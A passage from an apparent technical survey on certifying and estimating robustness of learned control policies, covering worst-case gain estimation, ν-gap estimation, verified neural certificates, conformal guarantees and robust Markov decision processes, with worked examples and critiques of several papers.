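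Estimating the norm takes so much data because the gain can peak at any frequency. The proof for passive testers compares a loop that does not respond at all with loops that each respond mainly near one of many frequencies. To tell them apart, the tester has to check all of those frequencies, and by then it has learned most of what a model would contain. The same limits apply to the simpler task of deciding whether the norm exceeds a threshold, which is what an engineer needs for the small-gain theorem.

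In their experiments, the simple method of fitting a model by least squares and computing its norm did about as well as the adaptive methods. Fitting a model is therefore usually the better choice for a noisy linear machine with a short response, since the model also gives the worst frequency and the peak-to-peak gain without further experiments. The limits come from noise, however, and a simulator can often run without it. Power iteration is more attractive in that case, especially if the simulated machine has too many state variables to identify easily.

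### The estimate as part of a training method

Keivan, Havens and colleagues used power iteration inside a training loop in *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *μ synthesis* is the search for a policy that keeps the worst-case gain small for every model error with a given structure. The standard method, *DK-iteration*, alternates between improving the policy (the K step) and improving the scaling of the signals (the D step). Both steps normally need a model of the machine. Keivan and colleagues replaced the model with an *oracle*, a routine that uses a simulator and power iteration to estimate the norm for any policy and scaling.

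The K step first estimates the current policy's gain, γ. It then trains a new policy in a game where an adversary is penalized γ² per unit of disturbance energy. The new policy lies well inside the set of policies with a gain below γ, so its gain should be smaller. The method measures that gain and repeats the game with the new value. The D step raises and lowers each scaling factor slightly, calls the oracle after each change, and moves the factor in the direction that lowers the estimate.

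An estimate that is too low is a problem in the K step, because the game solver must start from a policy whose gain is strictly below γ. If γ is below the true gain, the adversary's payoff against the starting policy is unbounded. Keivan and colleagues therefore added 0.1 to the first estimate and 0.005 to each later one. These margins must be large enough to turn a lower bound into an upper bound, but the required size can't be determined from the oracle's output. They recommend tuning the margins case by case.

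The test system was two simulated masses joined by a spring, with a 25% model error in each of the two actuators. The policy was a matrix that multiplied the full state, and each experiment lasted 100 steps. After five DK-iterations, the upper bound on μ was within 2% of the value that the standard method reached with a model. This took about 2,500 policy updates and 25 minutes on a laptop. A rough oracle can therefore be good enough to guide training, at least on a small linear problem. The method has no convergence guarantee, and the simulator must let the tester inject signals wherever the model errors act, which a typical reinforcement learning environment does not allow.

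### The distance between a simulator and a machine

The *ν-gap*, or Vinnicombe distance, measures how much the difference between a simulator and the real machine matters under feedback. For two linear systems G₀ and G, each with one command and one measurement, it is

δ(G₀, G) = max over θ of |G₀ − G| / √((1 + |G₀|²)(1 + |G|²)),

where G₀ and G stand for the frequency responses at θ. The formula applies only if the systems pass a *winding-number test*. The test counts how often the curves 1 + |G₀|² and 1 + G·G₀* travel around zero as θ runs through all frequencies, where G₀* is the complex conjugate of G₀. If the counts differ, the distance is set to 1, its maximum.

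The formula gives little weight to differences that feedback will suppress. Two systems that amplify commands by constant factors of 100 and 200 are 0.005 apart. Systems with factors of 0.5 and 1.5 are 0.50 apart, although their factors differ by 1 rather than 100.

The ν-gap between G₀ and G is useful because it can be compared with a controller's stability margin, b. The margin is one divided by the H-infinity norm of the map from disturbances at the command and the measurement to the system's input and output, or zero if the loop is unstable. The ν-gap is at most β exactly when every controller with a margin above β on G₀ also stabilises G.

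Computing the distance normally requires models of both systems. Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, estimate it from experiments. They apply the same input to the machine and to its model, take the Fourier transforms of both outputs, and multiply each frequency of the input by the mismatch at that frequency, as defined by the formula above. They scale the result to unit energy and use it as the next input. If the mismatch is 0.2 at one frequency and 0.1 at another, the first doubles relative to the second in every round and grows by a relative factor of 1,024 after ten rounds. The input concentrates on the frequency where the two systems differ most. The winding-number test uses only the first ten rounds, because later inputs contain too few frequencies.

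In a simulated test, the machine was a 172 MW gas turbine, and the model came from data on a 162 MW turbine. The estimated distance between the machine and the model, averaged over 100 runs, settled near the true value of 0.2172 after about 60 rounds. A controller with a margin above 0.2172 on the model would also stabilise the machine. The distance between two other turbine types was 0.3323. Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a controller tuned for one may also work on the other, but a guarantee would require a margin above 0.3323, and they did not measure the controller's margin.

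The last example shows why the winding-number test matters. The second system responds 1.8 times as strongly as the first and one step later. The frequency formula alone gives a distance of 0.93, but the winding numbers differ, so the distance is 1.

Without noise, this method's estimate also approaches the true value from below. An engineer who relies on the guarantee should therefore leave some room between the estimated distance and the controller's margin. The guarantee assumes a linear controller, so for a neural network it applies at best to small movements around a steady state.

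### A linear model fitted to trained policies

Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2025), in *Koopman-Based Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning With Application to Wireless Communications*, tried to bring neural network policies within reach of the H-infinity norm. A *Koopman operator* describes a nonlinear system as a linear one that acts on functions of the state instead of the state itself. An exact description usually needs infinitely many functions. Termehchi and colleagues used only the state, averaged over many runs, and fitted a matrix K that predicts the next average state from the current one. A change in the environment enters as a disturbance:

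x̄(k+1) = K x̄(k) + w̄(k).

They then calculated the peak of the frequency response from w̄ to x̄,

P = max over θ of σ_max[(e^(iθ)I − K)⁻¹].

Their main theorem states that the average state never moves by more than P·s, where s is the largest magnitude of the disturbance's spectrum at any frequency. From this they derived a bound on the change in return:

|change in return| ≤ L (Q + C + P·s + F·P·s) / (1 − β).

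L limits how fast the reward changes with the state and action, and F is the norm of a second fitted matrix that predicts the average action from the average state. Q and C measure how far individual runs scatter around the average in the changed and original environments. The derivation assumes that both environments have the same average starting state, that the fitted model is accurate, that the scatter is limited and that the reward has no jumps. Because of Q and C, the bound stays above zero even when the environment does not change.

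The test task was to fly a simulated drone that provides a radio link to 20 people moving around a 100 m by 100 m area. The policy chooses where the drone flies next, and the reward depends on how many people have a connection and how fairly the connection is shared. Termehchi and colleagues trained one policy with PPO and another with SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards randomness in the policy's actions. They report a P of 2,914 for SAC and 14,545 for PPO. When they changed the people's average speed, the radio noise and how much of the signal the air absorbs, the PPO policy lost considerably more reward than the SAC policy. They attribute the difference to PPO's larger P.

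The eigenvalues in the same table do not support this explanation. All five listed for each policy lie just outside the unit circle, so the fitted models are unstable. The frequency formula then gives a finite peak although the energy gain is infinite, as with the loop e(t) = 2e(t−1) + w(t). The theorem's proof treats the peak as a gain, so the theorem does not hold for either fitted model.

The peaks themselves don't match the eigenvalues either. If λ is an eigenvalue of K, then 1/(e^(iθ) − λ) is an eigenvalue of the inverse matrix in the formula for P. A matrix's largest singular value is at least the magnitude of any of its eigenvalues, so P must be at least 1 divided by the distance from λ to the unit circle. The paper does not make this check. For SAC,

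|1.0000035 + 0.0016401i| − 1 ≈ 0.00000484,

which gives a peak of at least 206,000.

| Policy | Printed eigenvalue closest to the circle | Distance | Smallest possible P | Printed P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.0000035 + 0.0016401i | 0.0000048 | about 206,000 | 2,914 |
| PPO | 1.0000801 + 0.0003729i | 0.0000802 | about 12,500 | 14,545 |

Rounding in the printed eigenvalue changes the SAC figure by only about 1%. The printed P for PPO is possible, but SAC's is too small by a factor of at least 70. The printed ranking therefore does not follow from the printed eigenvalues, although the calculation does not prove that SAC has the larger peak, because both figures are lower bounds. A coarse frequency grid might explain the error, since it could miss SAC's extremely narrow peak. At zero frequency, the same eigenvalues imply a response of at least 2,190 for SAC and 8,670 for PPO, which is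 much closer to the published pair.

The instability is probably an artefact of the fit. The fastest-growing mode listed for PPO would grow about 1,500-fold over the 60,000 steps of data used for the fit, but positions in a 100 m square can't grow that much. Termehchi and colleagues acknowledge that a more reliable fitting method may be needed.

The task also breaks some of the bound's assumptions. The reward jumps whenever a person gains or loses the connection, so no finite L exists. The bound has no term for radio noise and absorption, which change the reward for a given position but do not affect anyone's position and are not observed by the policy. A finite s also limits the total energy of the disturbance, but a permanent change in walking speed adds energy for as long as the run lasts.

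The only result that still holds is that, in simulation, this PPO policy lost more reward than this SAC policy under these particular changes. This is one comparison on one task, and the SAC policy also earned more during training. Fitting a linear model to a trained policy's behaviour remains a reasonable way to look for frequencies where the policy is weak, provided that the model is stable and predicts runs not used in the fit, and that its norm is not computed on a coarse grid. Even then, the norm describes average behaviour near the recorded data. Bounding the error of the nonlinear loop itself requires a certificate, such as a storage function that satisfies the dissipation inequality.

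## Proving an upper bound on the worst-case gain

A search gives only a lower bound on the gain, since an untested disturbance may be worse. An upper bound needs a *certificate*, a function that anyone can check against an inequality. For the energy gain, the certificate is a storage function V that satisfies the dissipation inequality,

V(next state) − V(state) ≤ γ²|w|² − |e|²,

for every allowed disturbance and every state in a region that the loop cannot leave. The difficulty is that the region contains infinitely many states. Checking a million of them has the same weakness as a million test flights, since a violation may lie between two samples. A proof has to cover whole ranges of states at once.

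### A certificate checked by hand

Take the machine x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where the error is x itself, and the policy u = −0.5x. The loop is then x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). A steady push of 1 holds the error at 2, so the gain is at least 2. To prove that it is no larger, try V = px² with γ = 2. Moving every term of the dissipation inequality to one side gives

4w² − x² − p(0.5x + w)² + px² ≥ 0.

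With p = 2, the left side equals ½(x − 2w)², which is never negative, whatever the disturbance. It is zero only when x = 2w, the steady-push case.

At γ = 2, no other value of p works, and below γ = 2, no value works at all. At γ = 2.5, any p between about 1.5 and 4.2 works, so a designer who accepts a slightly higher bound has many more certificates to choose from.

### Adding a neural network

Now suppose the command u cannot exceed 1 in size. The policy is still u = −0.5x for |x| ≤ 2, but u stays at −1 for x > 2 and at 1 for x < −2. This policy is a neural network with two ReLU units (a ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). Let the disturbance be at most 0.5 in size and the region be |x| ≤ 4. The state cannot leave this region, because the next state after x = 4 is at most 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

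When the system starts from rest, the state never exceeds 1, so the policy stays in its linear range and the true gain is still 2. How close an upper bound comes to 2 depends on how the proof handles the network.

**Quadratic constraints.** One approach replaces the network with an inequality that its output satisfies. Within the region, v = −u always lies between 0.25x and 0.5x, so

(0.5x − v)(v − 0.25x) ≥ 0.

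The engineer looks for a p and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 such that, for all x, v and w,

γ²w² − x² − p(x − v + w)² + px² − λ(0.5x − v)(v − 0.25x) ≥ 0.

The term with λ subtracts something non-negative whenever v is a possible network output, so the dissipation inequality follows. Since the left side is quadratic, the condition says that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalue. This is a *linear matrix inequality*, and standard solvers handle such problems quickly. Here γ = 4, p = 4 and λ = 32 work, because the left side becomes

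12(w − (x − v)/3)² + (5/3)(x − 4v)².

The proven bound is thus 4, twice the true gain. No certificate based on this constraint can prove a smaller bound, because the constraint also permits the policy u = −0.25x, whose gain is 4. The constraint does not capture the fact that the actual network responds that weakly only at the edge of the region. Extending the region to |x| ≤ 10 would raise the bound to 10.

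The alternative, **bound propagation with branching**, keeps the network and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain its output for a whole box of inputs. For states x between 1 and 3, the command u lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding the two ranges puts x + u between 0 and 2.5, although its true range is 0.5 to 2. The computed range is too wide because the addition ignores how u depends on x. *Branching* reduces this error by splitting the box. For states between 2 and 3, the command is exactly −1, and the computed range of 1 to 2 is exact. For states between 1 and 2, the computed range is 0 to 1.5, which further splitting can narrow.

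A verification program does the same with the gap between the two sides of the dissipation inequality. It discards every box on which the lower bound for the gap is positive and splits the others. In the example, two pieces, |x| ≤ 2 and 2 ≤ |x| ≤ 4, are enough to prove by hand that V = 4x² certifies a gain of 2.5. The tightest point on the outer piece is x = 4 with w = 0.5, where V falls by 15 and the inequality requires a fall of only 14.4.

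The remaining gap between 2.5 and 2 arises because V is quadratic. At γ = 2, the inequality requires p = 2 near rest but at least 4 at the edge, so no quadratic V can satisfy it in both places. Researchers have therefore begun to use neural networks for the storage function as well.

### Tighter bounds for each box

How long branching takes depends on how tight the bound for each box is. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) compares three bounds that start from the function's value at the centre of the box. The simplest subtracts Kr, where K limits the function's slope and r is the distance from the centre to a corner. The second uses the actual slope at the centre and a limit H on the curvature, which leaves an uncertainty of ½Hr². Halving r then cuts the uncertainty by a factor of four instead of two. The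 third also uses the curvature at the centre, and its uncertainty falls by a factor of eight. These bounds need valid limits such as K and H, so the method uses networks built to have a limited slope.

Wei and colleagues verify a property that is closer to a bound on peak error than to an energy gain. They require V to decrease whenever the state is further than a distance μ from its target, for every disturbance within a limit that may depend on the state. This guarantees that the state enters a known neighbourhood of the target and stays there. They tested the method on six simulated systems, including a robot arm and a drone that moves in a vertical plane.

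One of the algorithm's stopping rules reports success when the upper and lower estimates of the function's minimum are within a tolerance δ of each other. The minimum may then be as low as −δ, so a strict proof needs conditions with a margin of at least δ.

### Certified policies for a pendulum

Junnarkar and colleagues compared matrix inequalities with bound propagation on an inverted pendulum. The pendulum weighs 0.15 kg and is 0.5 m long. Its motor can produce at most 0.75 N·m of torque, barely enough to hold it horizontal, and the disturbance can add at most 0.075 N·m. The policy is a small recurrent network with two internal state variables. The pendulum itself has two more, so the whole loop has four.

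The policy and V were trained together on sampled states and disturbances. Gradient steps moved the samples towards violations of the conditions, because random samples alone can miss violations that occupy only a thin slice of the region. Training penalised the violations and widened the region whenever the search found none for several rounds. The program α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branching, then searched for the largest region on which it could prove the result.

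The four procedures differ in what they train and how they verify it. In the first test, the goal for each procedure was to prove that the gain from the disturbance to the pendulum's angle and angular velocity is at most 100. The second test had no outside disturbance, but an unknown model error could change the motor's torque by up to 25%, and the goal was to prove that V never increases.

| Procedure | Area, gain test | Minutes | Area, model-error test | Minutes |
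|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities, initial policy and V | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, initial policy and V | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| α,β-CROWN, initial policy, trained V | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| α,β-CROWN, both trained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

The table gives the area of the certified region in the plane of angle and angular velocity, in rad × rad/s, and the total minutes for training and verification. It does not rank the policies by gain, because every procedure in the first test had the same target of 100. The certified region is four-dimensional, and the area is that of its projection onto the plane. A pendulum position counts as covered if the proof holds for at least one internal state of the policy, so starting there with a different internal state may fall outside the region.

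In both tests, the first two rows use the same policy and the same V, so the 51-fold increase in the first test comes entirely from the analysis. The matrix inequalities use quadratic constraints in place of the sine in the pendulum's physics, the torque limit and the network's units, and each replacement allows behaviour that the real loop does not have. Training then increased the area by another 52%. The matrix inequalities took about two seconds, while verifying the fully trained policy took 26 minutes.

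Searching for violations also shows how much area the verifier might have failed to certify. For the fully trained policy in the gain test, the search found no violation in a region of area 13.1, and α,β-CROWN certified an area of 12.5, so a perfect verifier could have certified at most about 5% more area with the same policy and V.

A gain of 100 is a weak requirement. Under a constant disturbance of full strength, it allows a root-mean-square error of 100 × 0.075 = 7.5, in combined units of radians and radians per second, while a full turn is 6.3 radians. The guarantee that the pendulum never leaves the certified region is more useful.

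The result is also not a complete proof, for two reasons. Both sides of the dissipation inequality are zero at rest, and α,β-CROWN proves only strict inequalities, so Junnarkar and colleagues excluded a ball of radius about 0.03 around that point. They also chose the box for each check from sampled points plus a small margin, so the box could in principle miss part of the region. A separate argument near rest and a box guaranteed to contain the whole region would close these gaps.

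### Correcting the network's output

An older approach avoids analysing the network by correcting its commands. In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (2020), Donti, Roderick and colleagues first design a robust linear controller together with a quadratic function V that decreases at a set rate. At each state, they find the set of commands that make V decrease at that rate under every allowed disturbance. A final layer leaves the network's command unchanged if it is in this set and otherwise *projects* it, replacing it with the nearest command in the set.

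Suppose, for example, that the state changes at a rate of u + w, the disturbance is at most half of |x|, and V = x² must decrease at a rate of at least x². At x = 1 the worst disturbance is 0.5, so the command must be −1 or lower. The projection changes a command of −0.3 to −1 and leaves −1.7 unchanged. The linear controller's command always satisfies the condition, so the projection always has a valid command to choose. Training can also adjust the network through the projection, so the policy satisfies the condition during and after training.

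Donti and colleagues measured each policy's average cost in ordinary simulations and under disturbances that an optimiser chose for that policy. The table shows three of their five systems, with the ordinary cost first. RARL trains a policy against an adversary without proving anything about the policy.

| Policy | Synthetic system | Planar drone | Microgrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 / unstable | 7.7 / 137.6 | 0.61 / unstable |
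| RARL | 27 / unstable | 12.2 / 63.1 | 0.67 / 2.17 |
| Robust linear controller | 253 / 1,009 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 0.73 / 0.99 |
| PPO with projection | 33 / 2,321 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

The projected policy stayed stable everywhere and had a lower ordinary cost than the robust linear controller. But on the microgrid, its cost under attack was nine times that of the linear controller and four times that of RARL, which had no guarantee. The condition ensures that V decreases but does not minimise the cost along the way. The disturbance allowed in these tests scales with the state and the command, as a model error does, so the result does not cover a wind that keeps blowing while the drone is on target.

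### Policies that are stable for any weights

A policy's structure can also make the loop stable whatever weights training produces. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a conventional controller that already stabilises the machine, and uses a model called an *observer* to predict each measurement. The learned part of the policy receives only the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and adds its output to the conventional controller's command.

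This arrangement works because the observer receives the command. In a linear machine with an exact model, a change in the command shifts the measurement and the prediction equally, so their difference stays the same. The learned part's output therefore doesn't affect its own input, and the loop is stable as long as the learned part is stable on its own. Barbara and colleagues use a *recurrent equilibrium network* (REN) for this part. A REN is stable for every choice of its weights, so ordinary gradient training needs no stability check. They call the combination a Youla-REN, after the engineer Dante Youla, whose earlier work described all stabilising linear controllers in a similar way.

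The guarantee is that two runs with the same inputs converge, and that if their disturbances differ, the gain from the difference in disturbances to the difference in results is bounded. Barbara and colleagues prove that this structure contains every policy with these properties and no others, for linear machines and for nonlinear machines whose full state the policy observes exactly.

The result weakens for nonlinear machines with partial observations, because a command may then affect the size of the prediction error. Barbara and colleagues give the example

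x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) − η(t) + w(t),

where η is a known signal. With a steep but stable learned part and a constant disturbance of 2, two runs with different starting states never converge. They do stay within a tube whose width is proportional to the disturbance. The loop also keeps a finite energy gain, so the loss matters less for worst-case error than it does for repeatable behaviour. A finite gain can still be large, however.

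In one experiment, they trained policies on Doyle's LQG example with episodes of 100 seconds. An otherwise similar network that received the measurements instead of the prediction errors often destabilised the loop during training. Some versions of it looked good over 100 seconds but became unstable in longer tests. The Youla-REN policies approached the optimal cost and remained stable. That stability holds for the exact model, though, and a policy close to the optimal controller may share its tiny stability margin.

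A second experiment tested the effect of model error by varying the mass of the pole in a cart-and-pole balancing task from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. Barbara and colleagues used the small-gain theorem to cap the learned network's gain. The resulting policy was stable over the whole range in tests eight times as long as the training episodes. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, performed well on most masses when added to the same conventional controller, but became unstable with light poles when tests ran longer than the training episodes. LSTMs without a conventional controller did not reliably learn to balance the pole, and the best of them also became unstable in long tests.

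The structure greatly affected performance even among policies with a stability guarantee. The capped network performed much worse when it received the measurements instead of the prediction errors. Commands affect the measurements much more strongly than they affect the prediction errors, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only with a much lower cap on the network's gain.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

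All of these methods need a limit on the disturbance or the model error. If the limit is unknown, *conformal prediction* can estimate one from past runs. In *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2025) train a network to predict the model error and let the controller cancel as much of it as possible. They then simulate 540 further runs and record the largest uncancelled error in each. For a 95% guarantee, they take the 514th smallest of these values, s. The largest uncancelled error in a new run is at most s with probability at least 95% if the new run is *exchangeable* with the 540, which means roughly that all the runs come from the same source and their order carries no information.

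The second step is deterministic. The controller shrinks deviations from the planned path at a rate λ, so an uncancelled error of size s can sustain a deviation of at most about s/λ, apart from a factor for how the method measures distance. A run that starts close enough to the plan and has an uncancelled error of at most s therefore stays inside a tube of that radius throughout. In a simulated system with three state variables, 237 of 245 test runs (96.7%) stayed inside the tube. In a test with a small aircraft, all ten runs did, but that would happen 60% of the time even if the true rate were exactly 95%.

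Unlike a worst-case bound, a 95% guarantee places no limit on the error in the remaining 5% of runs, so a policy that crashes once in a hundred flights can satisfy it. The probability also averages over the choice of the 540 calibration runs, so an unlucky set could give a true rate a percentage point or two below 95%. Most importantly, the guarantee assumes that new disturbances come from the same distribution as those in the calibration runs. This assumption fails when an adversary picks the disturbance to do harm, or when the policy flies in the weather of a different season. A certificate that covers every disturbance in a set holds for any disturbance in that set, however it was chosen.

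Even using the tube can break the guarantee. If a planner keeps the drone further from obstacles because of the tube, the drone flies different paths from those in the calibration runs. One suggested fix is to split the calibration data, using one part to set the tube and the other for a second calibration. Guarantees can also weaken when a method combines several estimates. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) adds the failure probabilities of separate conformal bounds, so two 95% bounds together guarantee only 90%.

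Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, give a conformal bound for policies trained by reinforcement learning. It assumes that the learned policy has a lower total tracking error than a reference policy whose deviations are known to shrink, and that the reference policy's model errors are exchangeable with the calibration data. As printed, however, the bound says little about the size of the error. It limits

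√(sum of squared errors over κ steps) / κ

as κ grows. If the error stays at 5 m forever, this quantity is 0.5 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 10,000, so it tends to zero for any bounded error. Dividing by √κ instead would give the root-mean-square error.

### Model accuracy, region size and dimension

A certificate proved for a model applies to the real machine only if the proof accounts for the difference between them. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami show how to treat that difference as a disturbance when it has a known bound. Suppose the real machine and its model agree at the target, and their difference changes by at most 0.1 per unit of state and 0.05 per unit of command. If the policy's command changes by at most 2 per unit of state, the disturbance can reach 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.2 times the distance from the target. If the command can change by 20 per unit of state, the disturbance can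 reach 1.1 times that distance. The guarantee is strict if the bound on the model error is strict, and holds with 95% confidence if the bound does.

The region and the disturbance limit are also part of the result. In the hand-worked example, the loop stays within |x| ≤ 4 for disturbances up to 1. A steady push of 1.1 exceeds the strongest possible command, so no certificate can exist for a disturbance set that includes it. Enlarging the region can also raise the upper bound that can be proved with a given method, as it did with the quadratic constraints.

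Branching requires much more computation in high dimensions. In the worst case for Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami's algorithm with its simplest bound, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of boxes by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. This factor is 16 for the pendulum loop and about 1,000 for a system with ten state variables. Dividing each axis into ten produces 10,000 boxes in four dimensions, but 10²³ for Al Tasim and Sun's drone policy, which has 23 inputs. Checking that many would take about three million years at a billion boxes per second. Good bounds let a program discard large boxes early and avoid most of this work, but the worst case remains exponential. Matrix inequalities scale much better with dimension but give looser bounds, as seen in the pendulum tests.

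## Worst-case return over models, observations and rewards

A certificate bounds an error signal, such as the distance from a path. Reinforcement learning researchers more often measure robustness by *worst-case return*, the lowest expected return a policy can have over an uncertainty set. The set may contain models of the machine, false observations or alternative reward functions.

Suppose a risky action pays 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always pays 8. The risky action has an expected payoff of 9, so an ordinary learner prefers it. Now suppose its failure probability could be anything between 0.1 and 0.3. In the worst case, the risky action is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the safe action is better. The risky action remains better in the worst case as long as the highest allowed failure probability is below 0.2, so a designer who allowed at most 0.15 would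 still choose it.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In a *robust MDP*, P is unknown but lies in a set 𝒫. Garud Iyengar developed this model in *Robust dynamic programming* (2005), as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* (2005). The aim is to find the policy with the highest value of

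min over P in 𝒫 of E[ r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + … ].

An ordinary MDP has a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that may follow it. The robust version adds a minimum:

V(s) = max over a, min over P in 𝒫(s, a), of [ r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′) V(s′) ].

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed transition probabilities for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

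For example, suppose a drone earns 1 point per step when it flies fast and 0.4 when it flies slowly. It never crashes at low speed, but at high speed it crashes with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03 per step and then earns nothing more. With β = 0.99, always flying slowly is worth 0.4/0.01 = 40. Always flying fast is worth about 50.3 if the crash probability is 0.01, but only 25.2 if it is 0.03. An ordinary learner that assumes 0.01 would fly fast, while a robust learner would fly slowly.

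A computer can solve the equation by starting with V = 0 everywhere, evaluating the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most β, so with β = 0.99 the error at least halves every 69 passes. Pass k gives the value of a flight with k steps left. For about the first 40 passes, the drone's best choice is to fly fast, even in the worst case, because a crash near the end of a flight loses little reward.

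*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats the problem as a game against an adversary that picks the transition probabilities. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which it tries to minimise the return. Such an MDP always has a best strategy that depends only on the current state, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice between visits to the same state.

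### Rectangular sets

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is valid if the set is *rectangular*, which means that choosing transition probabilities in one place does not restrict the choice elsewhere. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the choices are independent across all state-action pairs, while in an s-rectangular set they are independent across states but may be linked across actions within a state.

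With an s-rectangular set, the best policy may have to be random, as one of Grand-Clément's small examples shows. From the starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, and action 2 has the two probabilities reversed. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives none, and both lead back to the start. Suppose that p could be anything from 0 to 1 but is the same for both actions. Always taking action 1 then gives no reward if p is 0, and always taking action 2 gives none if p is 1. A policy that chooses by tossing a coin reaches the good state half the time whatever p is. If the set were (s,a)-rectangular, the adversary could use p = 0 for action 1 and p = 1 for action 2, and no policy would get any reward.

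Real model errors in different states are often linked as well. Suppose a drone flies out along a line and back again, earning 10 points per leg in still air, 7 in a headwind and 13 in a tailwind. In a steady wind along the line, the round trip earns 20. A rectangular set that contains both kinds of leg also contains a headwind in both directions, so its worst-case return is 14. The policy gives up return to protect against a wind that reverses whenever the drone does. An engineer can reduce similar excess caution in a linear loop by using μ instead of the plain small-gain theorem.

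Robust Markov decision processes are harder to solve without rectangularity. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that errors in different states are often correlated in practice, but that the contracting Bellman operators behind the usual algorithms do not exist for non-rectangular sets. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that finding the best policy for non-rectangular sets is strongly NP-hard in general, even if the sets are convex. Grand-Clément shows that rectangular sets are exactly those for which a Bellman equation works for every reward function, starting state and discount factor.

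### The size and shape of the set

A common choice is to include every transition distribution P within a distance σ of a nominal distribution P⁰. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, list three such distances:

- total variation, Σ |P − P⁰|
- χ², Σ (P − P⁰)²/P⁰
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P ln(P/P⁰)

The table shows how much the choice matters. Each σ is set so that a nominal failure probability of 10% can rise to 30%, as in the opening example, and is then applied to rarer failures.

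| Distance | σ | Nominal 10% | Nominal 0.1% | Nominal 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 30% | 20.1% | 20% |
| χ² | 0.44 | 30% | 2.2% | 0% |
| KL | 0.15 | 30% | 5.1% | 0% |

In an uncertainty set defined by χ² or KL divergence, a failure that the nominal model rules out stays impossible at any σ. A policy trained on such a set is not protected against events missing from its simulator. Total variation allows for such events, but it treats a one-in-a-thousand failure almost as severely as a one-in-ten one.

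Rare events also make worst-case return hard to learn from experience. A learner that can practise only in the nominal environment may seldom see the transitions that matter most in the worst case. For χ² sets, Ghosh and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within ε of the best worst-case return after a number of steps proportional to

H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, for episodes of H steps with S states and A actions. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem. Doubling the length of an episode thus multiplies the data needed by 32. For KL sets their guarantee contains a factor of e^(2H²), which is e²⁰⁰ for an episode of only ten steps. The corresponding lower limit does not have this factor, so the real requirement may be far smaller. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), the same researchers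 replace the counts of states and actions with a measure of how complex the possible value functions are, which suits problems too large for a table of states.

### How worst-case return differs from gain

A gain measures an error signal an engineer has chosen, while a return adds up every term in the reward, including progress, effort and bonuses for staying in the air. The parked drone mentioned earlier has a gain close to zero, but its worst-case return is poor if the reward includes a bonus for flying.

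Worst-case return also averages over chance before it takes the minimum. In the opening example, the adversary can raise the failure probability to 0.3 but can't make a particular attempt fail, so the payoff of zero counts only as part of an average. Rare disasters can therefore have little effect on the score, just as they can under an ordinary average.

A robust MDP fixes the size of the uncertainty, so a worst-case return for σ = 0.4 does not cover a model at a distance of 0.5 from the nominal one. The game behind the energy gain instead penalises the adversary for each unit of disturbance energy, and the resulting bound covers both weak and strong disturbances. Some researchers use *regularised* robust MDPs, which are closer to this game because the adversary may choose any model but is penalised for that model's distance from the nominal one.

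### False observations

Now suppose the model is right, but at every step an adversary distorts the policy's observation of the true state s within a set limit.

For a policy that always gives the same command for the same observation, let A(s) be the set of actions that some permitted false observation would produce. The *worst-case value function* then satisfies the Bellman equation

V_wc(s) = min over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_wc(s′) ],

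which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* states in an equivalent form. The adversary in effect chooses the action, but only from those that the policy would take somewhere nearby. If the policy takes the same action throughout the neighbourhood of s, the adversary has no choice there.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Suppose a permitted sensor error can make two states look identical, but the agent should turn left in one and right in the other. Any policy will then do badly in one of the two states when it receives the shared observation. There may therefore be no policy that is best from every state.

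Training methods usually settle for keeping the damage small. Three that appeared in the earlier tests on simulated robots, SA-Reg, Radial and WocaR-RL, add a penalty to the ordinary training objective. Their inventors derived them from different principles, but the unified account connects each to a bound on the loss of return under attack. For SA-Reg the bound is

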